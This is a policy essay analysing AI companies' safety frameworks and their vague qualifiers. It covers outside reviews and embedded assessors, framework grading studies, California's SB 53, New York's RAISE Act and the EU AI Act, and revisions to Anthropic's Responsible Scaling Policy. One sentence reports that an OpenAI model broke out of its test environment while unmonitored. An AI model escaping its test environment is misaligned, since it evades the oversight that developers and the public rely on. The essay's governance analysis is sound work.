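Interpretations that are mostly unwritten are easy to lose. The Next Web reported that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026, a month before the company announced that it was rewriting the framework the team had looked after. If a team has worked out over many decisions what "reasonably hardened" means but has not written it down, its successors have to start again.

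### Procedure and substance

About once a year, Anthropic commissions outsiders to check whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers check whether the company took the required steps, not whether it reached the right answers.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found two lapses that illustrate the difference between checking procedure and checking judgment. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, which anyone with the dates could confirm. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic believed there was little risk that it had badly underestimated its models, but a reviewer would have to run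 better tests to check that.

| Commitment in Anthropic's policy | What a procedural reviewer can check | What a substantive reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | The publication dates | Whether the report contains enough to assess the risk |
| Analyse any newly released model that is "significantly more capable" | Whether somebody decided if the model qualified | Whether the gap in test results supports that decision |
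| Keep filters at least as robust as the first version | Whether the company compared them | How well both versions withstand attack |

Procedural review works best on commitments that were already checkable. It helps little with qualifiers, because a company could decide every borderline case in its own favour and still pass, as long as the right person made and recorded each decision.

External reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports assess their substance. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the public redactions are "material" to those disagreements. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish any concerns.

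The policy requires such a review in only two cases. One is when the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is over its threshold for automated research. The other is when the Trust requests a review, which it has had the power to do since April. Anthropic has gone further in practice. For the February report, it gave METR five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR published its original review alongside the updated one and expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as the update described.

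In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms also cover conflicts of interest, discussions with employees, and how to resolve disputes.

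People with this kind of access can check facts that were previously available only from the company. In July, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out of its test environment, and an embedded assessor whose scope included that test might have noticed. But unlike bank examiners, who work for an agency that can order a bank to change, these assessors can only publish and persuade.

Giving assessors access doesn't set a missing cutoff either. Suppose an assessor plants 1,000 violations and OpenAI's monitoring catches 970. The public would learn much more from that figure than from the word "robust", but OpenAI would still decide whether missing 3 percent "sufficiently" minimizes the risk.

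### Grading the promises

Outsiders without access have tried to grade the wording itself. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which grades frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, such as robustness and transparency. They warned that graders would have to make judgment calls. A grader deciding whether a framework is "robust" faces much the same difficulty as a reader interpreting the framework's own qualifiers. They suggested using surveys, audits, or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers after seeing what the others said.

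Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this difficulty by asking narrower questions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon and Microsoft | 18% each |
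| NVIDIA and xAI | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18 percent. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have greatly improved their promises by borrowing from each other.

The graders used a checklist for each criterion and gave a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Commitments worded "we may consider" scored lower than those worded "we will". The graders scored verbal and numerical thresholds separately. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got 50 percent for describing their capability thresholds in words. For numerical thresholds, eight of the twelve companies got 10 percent or less, and the graders cited "meaningful uplift" as a phrase that doesn't specify an amount. No company scored above 10 percent for putting a number on how well its safeguards must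 work, such as a limit on the share of attacks that succeed. OpenAI got 10 percent on a criterion that combines the severity of harm with its probability, because it states how many deaths count as severe but not what probability of them it would accept.

The study doesn't report how often its graders agreed. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored the fourth. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were "minimal". Without two independent sets of published scores, readers can't calculate a rate of agreement, as they can for the study of the White House commitments. But they can dispute individual scores, because the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores. The scale itself uses qualifiers, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between "partially addressed" (25 percent)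 and "moderately addressed" (50 percent) isn't always sharp.

How much this matters depends on which companies are compared. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising a company's score on one criterion from 50 to 75 percent would add 25 ÷ 65, or about 0.4 points, to its total. Three such changes could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, but raising Cohere to Anthropic's level would take 68, more than there are criteria. The study is therefore good evidence that some frameworks promise much more than others, but weak evidence about which company came first. G42's third place also deserves some caution because, as the study discloses, the graders' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

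The grades also measure what companies promise, not what they do. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind on wording alone, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

### California makes the company's words binding

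Under California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a court can decide whether a company kept its safety commitments and penalize it if it didn't. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, and the Attorney General can sue if the company doesn't keep to them. The court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

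Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what a court would count as a violation. If a company promises to review urgent alerts within an hour and misses its target every month for a year, that might be one violation or twelve. If it promises to review them "promptly", the court first has to decide what the word means.

The law also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages that risk, and about whether it has complied with its framework. It makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an honest and reasonable misreading of the framework could excuse OpenAI for saying that it had complied, but not for the missing safeguards, if the framework required them.

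The definition of catastrophic risk combines bright lines with loose words.

| Words in the definition | What remains open |
|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | How likely the harm has to be |
| "Materially contribute" | How much of the harm has to come from the model |
| Death of, or serious injury to, "more than 50 people" | Only which injuries are serious |
| More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Very little |
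| "No meaningful human oversight" of a cyberattack | How much supervision would take the attack outside the definition |

The legislature put a number on the size of the harm, which is easy to count, but used an adjective for its probability, much as the companies had done. A lawyer can easily tell that an attack killing 60 people is large enough to meet the threshold, but can't tell from the text whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year is a "material" risk.

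OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework restates the definition but mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities", omitting serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed none could meet the legal definition without matching OpenAI's example. The statute would prevail in court, but employees who rely on the company's summary might not realise that such an attack counts.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

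As passed by the legislature in June 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A judge, rather than the company, would ultimately have decided what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's law. New York still sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours, and adds a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

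| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who decides whether a company complied | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

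The European fines could be far larger. A 3 percent fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which has stricter requirements for wording than SB 53. It requires signatories to define risk tiers by what a model can do, make them "measurable", and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, a company can use other criteria.

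OpenAI wrote its legal framework partly to meet this code. It calls the framework's cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but the second tier depends on "substantial capability uplift", "reasonably hardened targets" and "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The tiers don't include OpenAI's pass marks for its tests, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The public document is only a summary of what the code requires, so a regulator who has the test results and pass marks might be able to measure a tier that the public can't. OpenAI has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, which the code also covers, and calls its approach there exploratory.

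Neither California nor the European Union appears to have fined an AI company under these rules yet. The California Attorney General's reported investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach may be the first real test of SB 53 if it leads to a case under that law.

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government more of the decision, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None has passed, and none would override stronger state laws.

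- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Of the three, the MONITOR Act would most directly change how qualifiers are used. Under SB 53, a company decides that its safeguards are sufficient, and the state may challenge that decision later. If a company needed approval before a release, an official would first have to agree that the safeguards were sufficient. The company would no longer be the first to interpret the qualifiers, though they might be just as vague.

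### The incentive to write loosely

A law that holds companies to their own words rewards vagueness, as does the courts' tolerance of puffery. If two companies use the same filter and testers get past it 2 percent of the time, the one that promised a rate below 1 percent has clearly broken its promise, while the one that promised "robust safeguards" may not have, even though the public is equally safe with both products and the first company told people more. SB 53 makes this worse by setting no minimum for how specific or strict a threshold must be.

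Some companies have loosened their wording. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, all from 2025.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | AI research accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
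| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

Both companies made these changes before SB 53 took effect, so the timing doesn't show that the law caused them, though the companies may have anticipated it. xAI may also have dropped its specific capability thresholds because they had become inconvenient, which can happen even if no court would ever enforce them. The thresholds appeared in its February draft, Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks in July, and the final version in August left them out.

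The compliance documents are tied more directly to the law. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, less than four months after critics accused it of breaking the law by not following its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now names the newer document as its framework under California law. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

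Having two documents may have an innocent explanation. The laws define harm and the models they cover in their own terms, and a company may want its voluntary policy to focus on larger dangers. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for threats such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems, which are far worse than 51 deaths. OpenAI copied its main thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons into the legal document without loosening them, but its promise to halt development if they are crossed appears only in the voluntary one. One would expect a company trying to limit its liability to leave that promise out, but the omission doesn't prove that this was OpenAI's motive.

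Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy fits the incentive less well. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The new one has a roadmap of goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments". But the reason Anthropic gave was that a company pausing alone may fall behind less careful competitors. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that he expected the change to upset some people and noted that the company had always been able to revise its policy. Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in a separate document, so it had less need to loosen this one for legal reasons.

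One reason for companies to avoid loose wording is that the California fine is small. A single maximum penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that the main duties cover, so a rational company would not give up much credibility to avoid it. Lawyers may still worry more about the publicity, or about another lawsuit that uses the violation as evidence.

The law may also still cover a promise that a company moves to a voluntary document. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. OpenAI has written that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". No court has ruled on whether a company can choose which document binds it. If a company falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy, the rule against misleading statements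 could apply whatever the document was called.

Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its legal framework, such as loosening it, must also publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The justification can be weak, but critics can see the change and respond to it. In the European Union, a regulator can reject a tier that nobody can measure, and the possible fine is large enough to matter.

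Precise wording can protect a company. If it promised a rate below 1 percent and an outside tester measured 0.6 percent, it can show that it kept its promise. A company that promised "sufficient" safeguards has no such evidence after a disaster, when a judge or jury may find it hard to believe that the safeguards were sufficient. Vague wording protects a company best when failures are small and frequent, and may leave it most exposed after a large one. Managers who expect to stay only a few years may care more about the small failures.

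Legislators could leave companies to write their own thresholds but give them an incentive to be precise. They could require every threshold to state its quantity, baseline, cutoff and test, and apply a strict default if a company omits any of these, as EPA does when a pollutant is missing from its list. A company that wrote only "meaningful uplift" would then have to add safeguards after any measurable uplift, unless it published a number and defended it.

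## The case for leaving words loose, and the record of precise commitments

A strict default for missing numbers would help only if companies could write good numbers, and some people who draft safety frameworks doubt that they can. Precise terms take a lot of work to write, and frontier AI may produce too few similar cases to justify that work. Numbers also go out of date, and people learn to meet a number without serving its purpose. Anthropic's policy is a good test of these claims because it began in September 2023 with several firm numbers, and the company has publicly explained why it dropped most of them.

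### When a rule repays its cost

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually costs more to create than a standard, but a standard costs more to use, because everyone who wants to obey it and every judge who applies it has to work out what it requires. The better choice therefore depends on how often the situation being regulated comes up.

Suppose a company would need 400 days of expert work to set a number for "meaningful uplift", but only 40 days to agree on the phrase. Applying the number to a model takes 2 days, while arguing about the phrase takes 20. After *n* decisions, the number has taken 400 + 2*n* days and the phrase 40 + 20*n*, so the totals are equal after 20 decisions. A company that makes four such decisions a year needs five years to make up the extra drafting time, and by then it may face dangers that the number doesn't fit.

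This is a good argument for loose wording in the largest decisions, such as whether an unfamiliar ability makes a model too dangerous to release, but a poor one for routine decisions, such as whether to exempt a customer from a filter, how fast to answer an alert and when to repeat a test. Safety staff could easily make 20 of these routine decisions in a month.

The calculation also leaves out the time that outside evaluators, regulators and the company's own employees spend interpreting the phrase. If five groups each judge four releases a year, they reach 20 decisions in the first year. The company pays to draft a rule but doesn't pay for the time others spend interpreting a standard, so it will tend to choose standards too often. It also knows better than outsiders what a safeguard costs, and a word like "reasonable" lets it exaggerate that cost.

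Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A driver who learns in court what "due care" required can drive better afterwards. But a standard for pandemic weapons comes too late if its meaning is settled only after the first disaster.

Kaplow also treats when a law's content is decided as a separate question from how detailed the law is. So a company that finds a single number too crude can write a more detailed rule, as EPA did with a separate cutoff for each pollutant, instead of falling back on an adjective.

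### Old numbers and gamed numbers

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic asked what a model could do after improvements that cost less than 1 percent as much as its original training, partly because thieves might improve a stolen model. The dollar limit therefore rises with the developer's training budget, although the danger depends on the attacker's budget. On a $100 million training run, the limit is $1 million, which a well-funded group could exceed. On a $5 billion run, it is $50 million, which few criminals could raise.

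Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that specific methods may go out of date as research advances. Its testers now had to match the effort it expected from potential attackers. The new wording is closer to the purpose but harder to check, since two assessors may expect very different attackers. A dollar amount revised every year could have served the purpose almost as well and been almost as easy to check as the original figure.

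Adjectives go out of date as well. Help that seemed "significant" in 2023 may seem ordinary in 2026, so the word's meaning can shift without anyone amending the document. When a number stops making sense, somebody has to amend the document, and outsiders can see the change.

The worry about gaming is often called Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people have to hit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, fears that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but neglect its purpose. Anthropic's record includes a mild example. Version 1.0 required tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

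But people can game a loose threshold too. One justification GovAI lists for version 3.0 is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since that would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. The thresholds were mostly verbal, so someone could avoid triggering one without manipulating a test score, by persuading colleagues that "substantially uplift" didn't apply yet.

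The incentive to game a commitment seems to depend more on what happens when a model crosses the threshold than on how the company words it. Numerical thresholds still make some gaming easier to detect, because an auditor can repeat a test with new questions but would find it much harder to reconstruct how a committee persuaded itself of a conclusion.

### The first numbers and the first lapses

Two of the numbers in version 1.0 worked together. Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective computation grew fourfold, and it aimed for tests that would give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

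The scheme was safe only if the margin between the first warning and the danger point was larger than the gap between tests. If danger begins at 600 units of effective computation, for example, and the margin is sixfold, the tests are meant to give a warning from 100. A model that narrowly avoids a warning at 99 units is tested again after a fourfold increase, at 396, and gets a warning before it reaches 600. But if the real margin is only threefold, warnings start at 200, and a model that avoids one at 199 units might not be tested again until 796, well past the danger point.

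In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's letter. Besides the round of tests that was three days late and the tests that lacked basic techniques, it reported two problems with the wording:

- It had replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an update.
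- In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It had no technique that could predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. Version 2.0, published the same day, loosened several terms.

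| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between tests | Three months, or a fourfold increase in effective computation | Six months of improvements after training, or a fourfold increase | Frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | Informal estimates of how further progress would affect results | Nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence |
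| Effort to draw out abilities | 1 percent of training cost | The effort expected from attackers | Specific methods may become outdated |
| Choice of tests | Specified in advance | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |

The late tests are a point in favour of precise wording. If Anthropic had promised to test its models "regularly", nobody could have called a three-day delay a breach. The deadline also led the company to explain the delay, which it said allowed better tests. Outsiders still depended on Anthropic to report the delay.

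Doubling the three-month interval was more than a delay of about 3 percent required, since a two-week grace period would have covered it. Anthropic's stronger reason was that teams needed more time to test well. That is a fair objection to three months but not to setting a specific interval, and Anthropic still set one.

The safety margin is a better example of precision failing. Anthropic wrote "6x" before anyone knew how to measure the distance between a model and a threshold, so readers may have mistaken an aspiration for a measurement. In version 1.0, Anthropic also promised to fix dangerous flaws promptly, for example in half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur, but that time was unknown.

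But Anthropic still needed a margin after it deleted the number, and readers no longer knew how large that margin was meant to be. The company could have kept sixfold as its stated aim and published its best estimate of the actual margin, with a range.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described version 2.0 as "more flexible and nuanced". SaferAI, which later helped grade twelve companies' frameworks, called the update a step backwards because it replaced precise terms with qualitative ones. In the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a reader complained that "practically nothing is predefined" and that the chief executive, who reviewed the evidence, had a huge incentive to release models. That goes too far about what was predefined, since Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger and its promise not to train or deploy dangerous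 models without adequate safeguards. But the critics were right that a company can more easily pick tests that suit it if it chooses them as it goes along.

Others had wanted Anthropic to move in the opposite direction. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively suggested that companies tie each set of safeguards to a yearly probability of harm, estimated before any safeguards were applied. If the highest threshold was 1 in 10,000, the one below it would be 1 in a million. A company that couldn't measure a sixfold margin would have struggled to tell 1 in a million from 1 in 100,000, so the numbers would mainly have made it show its estimates.

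### Two changes in the spring of 2025

Version 1.0 named its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later, but it committed to defining the abilities that would require ASL-4, and the tests for them, before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards.

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic announced that it would no longer keep to this kind of commitment, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it activated ASL-3 safeguards. Its reason for dropping the commitment is sensible, but the old promise would have required the company to say what came next at about the time outsiders most needed to know.

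The second change narrowed the range of potential model thieves that the ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working under a foreign government's control. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

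Its reason was that the weapons risk it had in mind came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and a widely shared trick for getting past the safeguards was more likely to cause that than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the risk. This second point is weaker, because a single employee who stole a model and posted it online could give everyone an unguarded copy.

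The wording had also confused people inside the company. According to Karnofsky, they disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop even skilled technical staff with authorised access to the model. He thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably didn't need some of the measures it worked hardest on to meet the narrower standard. A loose standard can therefore waste effort, because teams that read it differently will work towards different goals.

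The amendment settled that disagreement in favor of the reading that was easier to satisfy. This made the policy both clearer and weaker, and critics could see both effects because Anthropic published the new footnote and its reasoning.

### Dropping the pause

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections but moved the most demanding future ones, such as security against theft by governments, into the recommendations.

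In its announcement, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. By the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards might have been impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had written that the highest of its security levels was "currently not possible".

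Karnofsky argues more generally that a company that binds itself years ahead has to guess what will be good for safety, and if it guesses badly, the promise makes it harder to do the right thing later. Anthropic might have had to stop for years while less careful companies continued and when it couldn't convince anyone that the danger was real. He thinks a policy works best when it sets ambitious but achievable goals.

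The evidence Karnofsky finds most encouraging also favours loose wording. Both he and Anthropic credit the old policy with pushing the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests. The policy barred Anthropic from releasing an ASL-3 model until expert testers had tried and failed to get information from it that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse". The requirement included no number, and nobody had defined "significantly", but staff in many departments cooperated because a launch depended on the result. This is the company's own account of its motives, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a firm consequence can make up for a loose word when people inside the company take the goal seriously.

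GovAI's analysts at first disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and actually paused, kept it and used an escape clause, or dropped it openly. The original escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened it to cases in which a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The analysts thought that keeping this clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly, but worried that it had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised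 more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it was better to admit the change early than to break the promise quietly later. But people had relied on that promise. When a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. To Mowshowitz, the original reply sounded like an attack on anyone who questioned whether the policy was a strong commitment. He argues that public anger enforced the old commitments, so a company can't treat that anger as a reason to stop making them. He thinks goals are useful but are "weak precommitment devices" once a company decides it would rather not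 meet them. He wants Anthropic to say it is "intending" to do things and to reserve "committed" for promises it can't drop.

Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed the new reports but worried that without tripwire thresholds, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

Mowshowitz has the better argument about trust, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should have kept the pause as written, and he doesn't claim that it should have. The episode is weak evidence against precise commitments, because this commitment was never precise. Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, and it found even the thresholds it had defined "far more ambiguous" than expected. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". He also said that sensible, crisp thresholds had been extremely hard to specify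 years in advance, which is the best reason for leaving distant thresholds loose.

Anthropic's commitment would have required it to pause until it had the safeguards, whether that took a month or five years. It could have promised a shorter, fixed pause instead, such as 30 days (the time it gives outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report) without further training after a model crosses a threshold. The company would know in advance how much training time it would lose, and would have less reason to deny that a model had crossed the threshold. The pause wouldn't make a dangerous model safe, but it would give outsiders time to respond, and an auditor could check it against the training records.

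### Combining loose and precise terms

Drafters can keep a loose standard and add a precise minimum, as Anthropic already does in places. Its Risk Reports must cover internal models whose risks "significantly exceed" those of models in earlier reports, and "at a minimum" they must cover any model it is deploying internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That minimum applies only to very advanced models. Anthropic also requires outside reviewers to have no conflicts of interest, and at a minimum their organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The loose standard covers cases that nobody foresaw, and the minimum prevents the company from arguing that the standard doesn't apply to obvious ones.

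Examples can serve a similar purpose if they bind the company. Several of Anthropic's footnotes only give examples, which leaves the company free to decide that a similar case doesn't count. It could add that any case at least as serious as the example counts. A model would then meet the threshold if a team with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs could build a novel weapon with its help, whatever else "well-resourced" might mean. A badly chosen example would also bind the company, so it should pick cases it is sure about.

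Companies can keep numbers from going out of date by setting dates to review them. A review tied to an event, such as reaching the next safety level, is easier to put off or cancel than one tied to the calendar, as the promise to define ASL-4 showed. Each number could have an expiry date, with a stricter number taking over if the company hasn't published a replacement. Without that default, a company could drop an inconvenient limit by letting it expire.

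Where judgment is unavoidable, the company can publish its reasons. Karnofsky says that after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, colleagues considering changes to the filters often pointed out that they would have to explain them in the next update. This is one insider's recollection, but it describes a real deterrent to loosening a safeguard, and one that doesn't bind the company to a fixed rule. The reasons have to be specific, though. Critics could dispute Anthropic's argument about insiders because Anthropic named the threat and explained why employees mattered little.

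A single clause about testing could combine most of these methods:

- We will test each model often enough to notice dangerous abilities before they can cause serious harm, and at least every three months.
- We may be up to 14 days late if we publish the reason within a week of the missed date.
- The three-month limit expires on 31 December 2027. If we haven't published a new limit and our reasons for it by then, the limit becomes two months.

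This clause would have permitted Anthropic's three-day delay, and the public would have learned of it within about a week. Teams could still have asked for six months to build better tests, but the company would have had to defend the longer interval before it took effect.
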